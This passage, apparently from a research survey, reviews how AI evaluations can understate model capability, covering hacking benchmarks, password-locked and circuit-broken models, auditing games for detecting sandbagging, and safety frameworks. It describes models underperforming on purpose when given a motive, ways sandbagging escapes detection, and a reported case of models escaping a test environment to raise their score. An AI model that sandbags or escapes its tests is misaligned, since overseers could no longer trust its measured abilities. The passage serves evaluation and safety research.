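| Basic scaffolding, ten attempts | 43 |
| Improved scaffolding, five attempts | 79 |
| The same, with OpenAI's o1-preview writing the plan | 81 |

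The model stayed the same while the number solved rose from 26 to 79. Most of the rise can't be due to extra attempts, since the model solved only 43 with the basic scaffolding and ten attempts. With that scaffolding and one attempt, GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4, which solved 40, while o1-preview solved 49.

The two contributions to DeepMind's score cannot be separated. Turtayev and colleagues tested only OpenAI models, so their results don't show how Gemini 1.0 would have performed with better scaffolding.

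The basic scaffolding showed the model only its last five commands, cut each result to 500 characters and stopped after ten turns. Agents often found a flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. The improved version kept the full history, allowed 30 turns, installed more software and had the model write down its reasoning before each command. It also used a feature that kept commands and flags in a valid format.

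Turtayev and colleagues then removed or weakened parts of their best set-up one at a time. Without the format feature, it solved eight fewer exercises. Each of the other changes to the scaffolding reduced the total by two to four, which could be chance. Replacing GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini reduced the total by ten, so the model mattered too. But GPT-4o-mini still solved 71, far more than GPT-4o had solved with the basic scaffolding.

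Some of the successes may come from memory. An agent built on GPT-3.5 occasionally produced flags from other exercises. When Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right, though seven of those exercises may have been easy. Memory is a weaker explanation for GPT-4o's improvement because its training stayed the same, although more turns and attempts would have given it more chances to recall a flag.

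More recent work confirms that public exercises can overstate a model's ability. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, tested three models on exercises from past competitions and on new ones in live competitions. The models solved 14.4% of the old exercises and 6.3% of the new ones. The live competitions may have been harder, but two of the models' combined score on old exercises also fell, from 13.6% to 9.7%, when Lee and colleagues told them to use no prior knowledge of the exercises. A high score on public exercises may therefore be a poor lower bound for new ones, even with excellent scaffolding.

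### What a small budget can buy

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, asked how far someone could improve a single open model without outside help. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, which solved an average of 58% of 36 InterCode-CTF exercises in a single attempt. With less than $36 of computing, they raised its success rate to above 81%, or about eight more exercises.

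Researchers compared five ways to improve a model's performance on hacking exercises: allowing more attempts, allowing longer attempts, having the model rewrite its own prompt after a failure, having it redesign its workflow, and fine-tuning it on 33 of its own successful solutions. Rewriting the prompt worked best within the budget, but it requires starting afresh after each failure, which an attacker on a live system often cannot do.

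The fine-tuning results show why a tester should not choose a version of the model by its single-attempt score alone. After five passes through the 33 solutions, the model did better however many attempts it had. After ten passes, its single-attempt score was higher on the exercises the solutions came from, but its answers were less varied, so it solved fewer exercises when given many attempts.

### Altered exercises

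*Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) reports a perturbation test on 16 exercises, 14 from InterCode-CTF and two from Cybench, a harder set from professional competitions. The researchers rewrote each program without changing what it did, so the original way of solving it still worked. Their software checked every altered version against a known solution, which largely rules out the faulty items that complicated the kiwi dispute.

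The tests covered nine models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, in 13 configurations. Each configuration tried every version five times, so each score below comes from 1,040 attempts.

| Change to the program | Solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0 |
| New names for variables, functions and classes | 97.3 |
| Irrelevant comments | 97.0 |
| Redundant conditions | 95.1 |
| Unused functions | 94.3 |
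| Redundant loops | 88.5 |
| All four kinds of insertion | 64.0 |
| All four, plus new names | 55.7 |
| Scrambling by an obfuscation tool, alone or with other changes | 22.9–28.8 |

Changing the names made almost no difference, so the models were not relying on recognising familiar ones. They could still have remembered how to solve an exercise, because the method stayed the same.

The models solved 64% of the versions that combined all four insertions, but would have solved about 82% if the insertions had acted independently. This gap appeared even though Honarvar and colleagues limited each insertion to keep the program's overall length similar.

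The scores on scrambled programs overstate how well the models handle scrambled code, because three of the 16 exercises only require running the program, which nearly every model could do whatever the code looked like. Those three account for almost 19 points of each score. On the other 13 exercises, the models solved only about 5% to 12% of the scrambled versions.

In the study, 97.9% of failures occurred because the model reached the limit of 200,000 tokens, and wrong flags caused only 1.1%. This makes that result weak evidence that current models cannot deal with scrambled code. In one failed run that Honarvar and colleagues examined, DeepSeek's model made an error in its first script for unscrambling the program. It later wrote one that worked, but had too few tokens left to finish.

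Reaching the limit doesn't prove that a model was close to succeeding, because a hopelessly stuck model that never submits a guess will reach it too. Rerunning the failures with a larger budget would help separate these cases, but Honarvar and colleagues did not do this because of the cost. They did try higher reasoning settings on four models under the same limit, but this made little difference.

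The models' tool use gives some reason to expect their performance to recover. They made 8,776 tool calls on the programs with all four insertions, compared with 4,440 on the originals, and many of the extra calls searched the code for the parts that mattered. This helps explain how they still solved 64%. It also suggests that they needed more work to reach the same solution, which a fixed budget can cut short.

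### Larger token budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has used far larger budgets on its own hacking exercises. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As an equation,

$$s(B) \approx s(B_0) + b \log_2\frac{B}{B_0},$$

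where $s(B)$ is the success rate with a budget of $B$ tokens, $B_0$ is a starting budget and $b$ is the gain per doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so $b$ would be about 5.4 points. The pattern must end somewhere, since no model can exceed 100%, but the cost did not put it out of reach. An average run with the 50-million limit cost about $10.

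AISI researchers then looked for the point at which the gains stop. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, report that all ten models they tested on 71 capture-the-flag exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens. They measured this as

$$g = \frac{s(50\text{M}) - s(25\text{M})}{\log_{10} 2}$$

and counted a model as still improving if $g$ was at least one percentage point. This is a low bar, because a model could pass it by gaining only 0.3 points between 25 and 50 million tokens. The result shows that the curves had not gone completely flat, but not that much more ability remained to be found.

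Token budgets matter most for long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) describes The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have reported that none of the models could do the task.

The same work estimates the leading models' time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about two hours to 14. The higher figure is uncertain. In May, AISI had described the longest task in this set as taking 12 hours, so 14 hours is an extrapolation unless AISI had since added longer tasks.

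More computation does not always help. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the token budget on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, from 16,000 to 10 million added only 0.3 points. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance on The Last Ones plateaued at a low level within a budget of 100 million tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues think the model had reached the limit of its ability.

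A score that stays flat as the token budget grows is better evidence of inability than a low score from a short run. It gives an evaluator some reason to assume a small $\delta$, the allowance for better settings that nobody tried. But it covers only the token budget, and McFadyen and colleagues warn that different scaffolding might produce gains where more tokens did not.

### Where models stood in 2026

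The 2024 InterCode-CTF scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) still uses the benchmark, but to test small models that people can run on their own computers.

Leading models now solve much harder exercises almost every time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) describes six tasks that would each take an expert eight hours or more. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt under a limit of only 2.5 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt under the same limit, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed it.

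A later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulated network, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. The model started with access to both networks, and neither had active defences, so these results do not show that it could break into a well-defended company.

Some other models still score low. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gave four models ten attempts at each Cybench exercise, and they solved between 17% and 27% of the set. It attributes this to "the current limitations of frontier LLMs", a broad conclusion to draw from four models. One of the four, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, solved none of the hardest exercises, but it sometimes gave general advice on how to solve an exercise without carrying it out. The report calls these responses "soft refusals" and says they may have contributed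 to the model's failure on the hardest exercises.

More tokens may not help much if a model only gives advice instead of carrying out the task. ARC Evals, a testing group since renamed METR, classed such behaviour as a "spurious" failure in its guidelines, along with bugs and formatting errors. It told evaluators to fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. It also suggested that a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove ethical refusals, although it had not tested its categories experimentally when it published them.

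## Models trained to hide what they can do

In the cases so far, testers could show that a failure was misleading only by finding a set-up in which the model succeeded. When they found none, as with Gemma-2B on the mathematics problems, they couldn't tell whether the model lacked the ability or they had stopped searching too soon. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by taking a model that can do a task and training it to do badly unless the prompt contains a password, which is a set string of text. They can confirm that this password-locked model still has the ability by entering the password. If a tester without the password then concludes that the model can't do the task, the researchers know that the tester is wrong.

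Password-locked models are a type of model organism, a model that researchers train to have a problem so that they can test methods against a known answer. The problem here is a simple stand-in for sandbagging.

### Unlocking a model by fine-tuning

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, introduced the method. They trained each model on two kinds of example. Without the password, a problem $x$ came with a weak model's answer, and with the password it came with a strong model's answer:

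$$x \mapsto \text{weak answer}, \qquad \text{password} + x + \text{password} \mapsto \text{strong answer}.$$

For programming, the weak answers came from Pythia-1B, a small open model that codes poorly. The locked model started as a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model that was much better at programming, but it learned to imitate Pythia whenever the password was missing.

Greenblatt and colleagues then acted as testers who didn't know the password and fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers. On tasks with long answers, such as programming, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. A model can't learn to solve hundreds of other programming problems from one worked solution, so the training must mostly have unlocked an ability it already had. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, needed a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt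 and colleagues suggest this is because a one-letter answer carries less information than a long one and is easier to memorise.

The demonstrations also had to be good. When they came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama-7B but often stayed far below their real level, no matter how many demonstrations the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for hacking and weapons-related abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Low scores after such training are therefore weaker evidence of inability than they appear.

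A tester who can recognise a right answer but can't write one can use reinforcement learning instead. The model tries many answers, and training reinforces the ones that succeed. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming. It did worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which solves so few of the problems that training had little to reinforce.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared more methods. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that, in that comparison, prompting and fine-tuning could both bring out hidden abilities, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Steering, which adds a fixed amount to a model's internal activity while it runs, failed. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

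### A blinded test of five models

In those experiments, the researchers knew which models had a lock, but a real evaluator would not. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested evaluators who lacked that knowledge. Researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the safety research group FAR.AI split into two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and the other had to work out which ones were sandbagging.

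The tests included 78 exercises from InterCode-CTF, the hacking benchmark described earlier. A model called Cedar sandbagged on many of the tests, while one called Oak did so only on the hacking exercises. A model counted as a sandbagger if it scored at least 10 points higher with its password than without it on at least one test. Honest models could score at most five points below the models they came from, since a larger drop might have reflected a hidden ability.

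The blinded team spent up to 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying prompts and examining internal activity. It then had another 80 person-hours when it could also train the models. A verdict counted as correct if the team gave a sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging, or an honest model at most 50%.

| Model | What it did | Team's probability of sandbagging, without training (%) | With training (%) |
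|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25 | 96 |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking exercises | 93 | 49 |
| Maple | Honest | 91 | 49 |
| Baobab | Honest | 92 | 92 |
| Yew | Honest | 95 | 95 |

The team classified one of the five models correctly without training and two with training. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, and the team probably exaggerated its confidence because the rules rewarded extreme answers. But before the training phase, it had declared that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy.

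Even the correct verdict on Oak was partly luck. The team was 92% confident that Oak was sandbagging on a set of reasoning tasks, when it was actually performing honestly on them, and only 75% confident that it was sandbagging on the hacking exercises.

Most of the early mistakes came from prompting. The team gave the models worked examples and 16 different system prompts, expecting sandbaggers to improve more than honest models. Honest models often improved as much or more, sometimes after prompts that seemed unrelated to the task. Cedar improved less than Yew. Ordinary models' scores also vary with the prompt, so the team never found a principled way to tell whether a gain was evidence of sandbagging.

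Yew shows the opposite mistake to auxiliary oversight. The team found it suspicious that Yew kept repeating failed commands, but Yew was just a weak model. It was functionally the same as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small honest model that the team had for comparison.

### Training on the right task

Training helped much more. For each test, the team repeatedly trained the suspect model on one transcript of a stronger model solving a task. Cedar's scores rose most on the tests where it had been sandbagging most, and always ended above its scores with the password.

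The team ran out of time before it could train Oak on a hacking transcript. It trained Oak on reasoning and programming tasks instead, saw no improvement on the hacking exercises, and lowered its probability that Oak was sandbagging on them from 75% to 45%. After the game, the researchers trained Oak on a single hacking transcript and its score rose by about 35 points, which showed that the results from training on other tasks had falsely reassured the team.

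Cedar did respond to training on other tasks. Training on one transcript from GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, raised its hacking score by 17 points. The two models probably differed because Cedar underperformed broadly and Oak selectively. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues similarly found that training on one locked subject usually unlocked the others, even when each had its own password, but that training on a subject they had not locked was not very effective.

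Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests, another common remedy, did not raise either sandbagger's scores and mostly lowered them. A developer who relies on a model trained this way to find the limits of an ability may therefore still underestimate that ability.

### Unlocking, improving and teaching

Training raised Oak's hacking score by 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13, so about 22 points of the gain must have come from something other than unlocking the hidden ability. The researchers also kept whichever stage of training gave the largest gain on the test, which favours lucky results. Some of the rise may be improvement that an honest model could make too, since Baobab gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond after the same treatment.

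In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), training clearly taught models the answer. The computer opponent always responded in the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves in its one demonstration. Most models scored nearly 100%, but this doesn't show that they had been hiding any skill at the game.

These complications make fine-tuning a poor way to tell whether a model was sandbagging, but they matter less for a claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability. If a little training raises a model's hacking score to a dangerous level on fresh exercises, anyone who can train the model can get the same result, whether it had been sandbagging, had been using its tools badly or had learned quickly. The explanation matters more when outsiders can't train the model, because a sandbagging model could use its hidden ability without training, while one that needs the training could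 not.

Similarly, Taylor and colleagues advise developers to routinely train models on the evaluated task, because they found underperformance easier to remove than to detect.

### Editing a model's internal state

Two studies from 2026 recovered hidden abilities without changing a model's weights. Le and colleagues call their method reference-grafting. At each layer of processing, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers, $h$. They averaged the states of a locked model with and without its password. The difference between the averages gives a direction, $v$, scaled to length 1. The product $h \cdot v$ measures how far the current state lies along that direction, and grafting replaces this position with its honest value, $t$:

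$$h' = h + (t - h \cdot v)\,v.$$

The graft leaves the rest of the state unchanged, so it supplies no answers to particular questions. In eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, it recovered 94% to 101% of the accuracy the lock had removed on multiple-choice science questions. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. Changing the state along a random direction recovered almost nothing.

The method also explains why ordinary steering can fail. In a small Qwen model, the locked state lay at about −28 along the direction and the honest state at 68. As Le and colleagues moved the position from one to the other, accuracy stayed low for much of the way and rose sharply at around 61% of the distance. An evaluator who gradually strengthened the intervention but stopped before that point would have seen little change in accuracy and might have concluded that the model had no hidden capability.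 Flat curves in general can mislead in this way, although the token budgets discussed earlier work quite differently.

Grafting is less useful to a tester than its scores suggest, because Le and colleagues used the password to find the honest state, and someone who has the password doesn't need another way to unlock the model. Honest examples from school science recovered about 90% of the accuracy lost on WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge. Without any use of the password, recovery was only about 28%.

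Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, tested when a single graft works. In their account, the early layers record whether to underperform and a later layer uses that record to select an answer, so a graft has to come after the record last changes and before the answer is selected. Their grafts recovered the ability in 28 of 33 runs across models prompted, fine-tuned or trained by reinforcement learning to underperform.

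The grafts failed at every layer on circuit-broken models. These models start with an ordinary password lock, then undergo further training that disrupts their internal states whenever the password is missing. Because the disruption recurs across successive layers, a single correction doesn't last.

Le and colleagues found that fine-tuning could fail on such models too. With the password, their circuit-broken model was within four percentage points of the original model's accuracy, so it clearly had the ability. Without the password, grafting made it slightly worse, and none of the other methods they tried, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19% of the lost accuracy. An evaluator who relied on those methods would have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the ability.

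Scoring was a problem here too. Le and colleagues tested grafting on a circuit-broken model that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. Grafting seemed to recover 89% of the loss when they measured only the probability of the answer letter. But the model's text was often incoherent, and the recovery fell to 35% when they counted only coherent answers.

### Why the best method depends on the lock

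*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on four locked versions of the open model Mistral. Two had a password lock and two were circuit-broken, and each pair included one base model and one trained to follow instructions.

| Method (% correct) | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruction-trained | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-trained |
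|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Writing the start of the model's reply | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning a small added set of weights | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Random noise in the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

On the password-locked models, five examples in the prompt recovered far more capability than fine-tuning did, but on the circuit-broken base model, fine-tuning scored more than twice as high as the five examples. No method in the table was best on all four models.

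This seems to contradict the results in which one demonstration was enough. One likely reason is that Niyigaba and colleagues took their demonstrations from MMLU, while *The Elicitation Game* built its locks around hazardous knowledge. Fine-tuning may therefore have failed for the same reason it failed with Oak. That can't be the whole explanation, because Niyigaba and colleagues also trained a few selected parts of each model, called attention heads, on demonstrations from the same source and got 52.3% and 51.6% on the password-locked models. The number of demonstrations may matter more. Their other experiments used between four and 16, and if this one did too, it used far fewer than the few hundred that Greenblatt and colleagues needed for multiple-choice questions.

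The fine-tuning figures are also averages over five runs. On the password-locked base model, the runs had a standard deviation of 17 points, so some must have scored well above the 28.2% average. As with prompts, a claim that a model can't do something depends on its best run.

The reversal may occur because a password lock makes a model's behaviour depend on the prompt, so adding correct answers to the prompt can change that behaviour directly. Circuit-breaking disrupts the processing itself, which changing the weights may be better able to undo. This explanation is incomplete, because writing the start of the model's reply also changes only the input, and it worked very well on one of the circuit-broken models.

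The effect of adding worked examples also depends on the model. Niyigaba and colleagues instructed two unlocked models to underperform, then added five worked examples to the prompt. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on MMLU rose from about 27% to 73%, while a larger Mistral model's fell from about 24% to 16%.

Results with random noise vary just as widely. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* that small random changes to the weights should harm an honest model but might disrupt a sandbagging model's underperformance. They divided the best score with noise by the score without it. Honest models had ratios close to 1, while one password-locked Mistral model more than tripled its score on WMDP. In the auditing game, though, the average ratio was only 1.09 for sandbagging models and 1.04 for the others. On Le and colleagues'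 eleven locked models, noise recovered at most 3% of the lost performance.

Taylor and colleagues note that noise typically doubled the scores of models they had instructed, rather than trained, to sandbag. An instruction may be easier to disrupt than a trained habit. A ratio can also exaggerate how much ability noise restores. Suppose a model avoids the right answer so often that it scores 5% on four-option questions. If noise makes it answer at random, it will score 25%, five times as high, without revealing any hidden knowledge.

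Testers can't tell from the score on a failed test whether a model is locked, or what type of lock it has. A method that works on one kind of model organism may fail on another, so testers have to try several methods and take the best result.

### Underperformance that looks like brittleness

A model that underperforms selectively can look brittle. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained models to show a capability only when a question was in a certain format, instead of when the prompt contained a password. On a perturbation test, such a model would do well in one format and badly in another. LLaMA-2-13B, which had not been trained to hide anything, behaved in much the same way when a formatting change of two colons sharply reduced its accuracy. Scores alone would not distinguish a hidden capability from ordinary brittleness.

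Oak's failures looked ordinary too. It often made faulty tool calls in the hacking exercises, but so did the small honest model, and different prompts improved its score by eight points. A tester who had read about GPT-4o's recovery with better scaffolding would reasonably have attributed the failures to the tools.

Other sandbagging resembles sensitivity to the order of the options. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama-3-8B followed an instruction to underperform mostly by favouring certain positions in the list. It chose option E 31.8% of the time and option F 26.1%. Shuffling the options moves the right answer in and out of those positions, so the model's answers switch between right and wrong. A tester who didn't know about the instruction would probably diagnose a simple position bias.

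This habit also defeats a test that clinical psychologists use for people who may be faking an impairment. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains that someone who doesn't know the answers to a multiple-choice test should score near chance, so a person who does significantly worse must know the right answers and be avoiding them. But small models that followed an instruction to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding right answers. If the right answers are spread evenly over the positions, this produces a score near chance, just as real ignorance would.

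A score below chance does not prove that a model is sandbagging. GPT-4 did much worse than guessing on the transparent-container stories, probably because of the misleading label. A score below chance is stronger evidence of faking in people, because the tests given to patients are simple and contain nothing to lead an honest patient towards the wrong answer.

Fine-tuning offers a better recovery test for altered items. The tester trains the model on some of them and then tests it on others. If the model recovers after one or a few demonstrations, inability did not cause the original drop. Continued failure after hundreds of good demonstrations of the same task would be much stronger evidence of a real limit than the original drop, though circuit-broken models show that it still isn't proof. The answer key has to be right, since training on faulty items would teach the model their mistakes.

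The training also has to match the test items. Oak shows that training on a related task can miss much of what a model can do, which is another reason not to conclude much from Phi-3.5's failure to improve on the mathematics problems with two extra clauses.

### Evidence from models without a trained lock

Models trained to hide a capability are useful because researchers know what is hidden, but strategic sandbagging would arise differently. A model would have to recognise a test, see a reason to fail it and decide how to fail convincingly. Most of the evidence that unmodified models can do this comes from settings in which someone told them to underperform or gave them a reason to.

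Tice and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Meinke and colleagues in which a system prompt encouraged the model to do its best. The model then found a developer's note in some files saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well on a mathematics test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1 underperformed, although nobody had told them to. Mistral Large did the same in a version adapted by Tice and colleagues. Its best score with noise was about 1.5 times its original score, compared with 1.08 times when the note warned against doing badly. This is closer to strategic sandbagging than any password lock is, but each ratio comes from a single measurement, and the researchers had planted the reason to fail.

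More recent work has a similar limitation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which several commercial models underperformed markedly when prompts gave them a target accuracy. Models that were better at following instructions were more prone to underperform, as one would expect if they were doing as they were told. *Propensities Please* (2026) sets up a test in which a model that scores high on a dangerous-capability evaluation would be modified and could no longer pursue its goal. This gives the model a motive to underperform, but the prompt also tells it that it should covertly do so.

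A model's reasoning can include a plan to underperform even when its answer is correct. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that cues about the consequences of an evaluation caused models that had not been trained to deceive to underperform. On programming tasks, however, the models' reasoning included plans to sandbag, but the code they wrote was still correct. The paper suggests that having to produce a program that runs makes sandbagging harder.

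In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal hacking evaluation escaped their test environment and got into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tan and colleagues cite an analysis that attributes this to the pursuit of a higher score, which is the opposite of sandbagging. The incident still suggests that advanced models can act on how a test is scored in ways their testers did not intend.

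### Whether real sandbagging would be harder to undo

Fine-tuning may work less well on a model that sandbags for its own reasons. A password lock can be a simple rule added to a finished model in a short round of training, and such changes may be easy to reverse. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models with the lock in place from the start. These needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked later. They did eventually unlock, but they had only 18 million parameters and were composing simple functions.

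A strategic model might also respond to the training itself. Taylor and colleagues describe a model that performs well whenever it suspects it is in training, so that training has nothing to correct, and underperforms elsewhere. Under reinforcement learning, a strategic model could instead fail so consistently that it never produces a good answer to reinforce. The mathematics model that imitated Pythia-1B caused a similar problem, though it was not acting strategically.

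Other differences could make real sandbagging easier to find. The locked models had learned when to fail, so they didn't need to reason about it. A model that has to work out whether it is being tested, and which mistakes will look natural, might reveal this in its written reasoning. Taylor and colleagues think that today's models would probably not sandbag undetectably without specific training, but they don't offer strong assurance of this. Developers may have other grounds for thinking that a particular model isn't sandbagging, but they can't establish this by successfully unlocking password-locked models.

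That leaves Barnett and Thiergart's objection that nobody can write correct demonstrations for abilities no human has. It may also be impossible to write them for open-ended research projects. If people can't judge the results either, reinforcement learning won't help. Testers would then have to train the model on tasks they can check and hope that the effect carries over to the tasks they can't, but it did not carry over with Oak.

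## How developers and regulators rule a dangerous capability out

These problems are unsolved, but developers still have to decide whether to release their models. Guidelines and codes of practice therefore set out how hard a tester must try to make a model succeed before its failure counts as evidence that it lacks a dangerous capability.

### What a failure has to survive

METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines are an early example. They are meant to produce a score that reflects what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work, since a thief could fine-tune a stolen model and a large number of users will try many prompts. The tester first gives the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, then adds the best scaffolding available and improves the set-up on practice tasks. The final score comes from a separate set of tasks.

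The tester then reads the failures and sorts them into three groups. Spurious failures, such as refusals, need fixing even in the final test. "Real" failures, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical idea, have no obvious remedy. The tester must try to fix these on the practice tasks, but any that appear in the final test count as failures. The third group is trade-offs, where a fix that helps on one task could hurt performance on another. For example, a model may check each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens.

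Under these rules, several of the drops described earlier would not yet count as inability. The kiwi problem may be ambiguous, which would be a bug in the task. The scrambled hacking programs are harder to classify because nearly all the failed runs hit the token limit. Hitting the limit is a bug if the limit was set wrongly and a trade-off if the model used its tokens badly, and the tester has more work to do in both cases.

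The guidelines also limit evaluators' discretion. Decisions about which runs to exclude or repeat should never lower the total score. Evaluators explain in writing why each imperfect run in the final test fell short, and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Another team can later check this declaration by trying to beat the score.

Developers who sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to test models that could pose systemic risks with state-of-the-art methods that minimise under-elicitation, such as fine-tuning, scaffolding and extra computation. They also agree to minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, such as by sandbagging. Their elicitation must at least match what realistic misusers could manage and give the model at least the tools it will have in ordinary use, so a low score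 from a single prompt would not be enough. When they judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin for errors in the assessment, including under-elicitation.

### OpenAI and the Critical level for hacking

OpenAI's safety framework sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, without a person guiding it, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from only a general goal.

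On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that its unreleased model Astra had performed strongly enough in preliminary tests that the company "cannot rule out" the Critical level. OpenAI had not yet shown that Astra had either of the capabilities that define that level. It nevertheless tightened its security controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet them, which placed the burden of proof on the claim that the model was safe.

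OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on 1 September that Astra met the threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

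OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the strongest evidence, which came from tests on a browser and an operating system. Astra worked at its highest reasoning effort with web access, standard research tools and up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. Human experts supervised but could not offer ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Without that rerun, the first success would have been weak evidence about hardened targets because the test item was faulty.

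Irregular, an outside security company, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. If failures set an upper bound on capability, this result would count heavily against the Critical designation. OpenAI gave more weight to its own successes, which is consistent with its statement that evaluations show only a lower bound on what a model can do. Two targets are weak evidence for "many" hardened systems, so OpenAI also chose caution where some doubt remained.

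### The same model in biology

OpenAI also had to decide whether Astra reached Critical in biology, which would mean, for instance, helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new biological threat. Here it reached a negative conclusion. It used four tests of biological prediction and, for dual-use topics, a "helpful-only" version of the model trained not to refuse. These are the best results it reported for any version of Astra:

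| What the model had to predict | Best score | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus shell package | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations change a human protein's function | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which bat coronaviruses enter which animals' cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations appear next in evolving viruses and plasmids (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

All four results fell below OpenAI's thresholds, and the company concluded that Astra did not need to be treated as Critical in biology. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary. Surveys of 14 outside experts informed three of them, and OpenAI writes that setting a threshold in these cases "is difficult". The conclusion therefore depends on judgments about where danger begins as well as on how fully the tests brought out Astra's ability.

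A low score can be weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, as a test that OpenAI is retiring shows. Astra had to pick out the one protein in each group of five that would bind to a target, but was not told that there was only one. It scored 0.0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. Choosing one protein at random would succeed about 20% of the time, so the zero may reflect Astra's approach to answering more than its knowledge of proteins.

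For the lower, High level in biology, OpenAI corrected for refusals by counting each one as a success. Astra answered 38 of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge correctly and refused 16, so the correction raised its score from 63.3% to 90.0%, above the 80% threshold. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores, which on this test would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. OpenAI calls its corrected score a conservative upper bound, but the correction accounts only for refusals. If a poor prompt or a missing tool led Astra to a wrong answer, the answer still counts as wrong.

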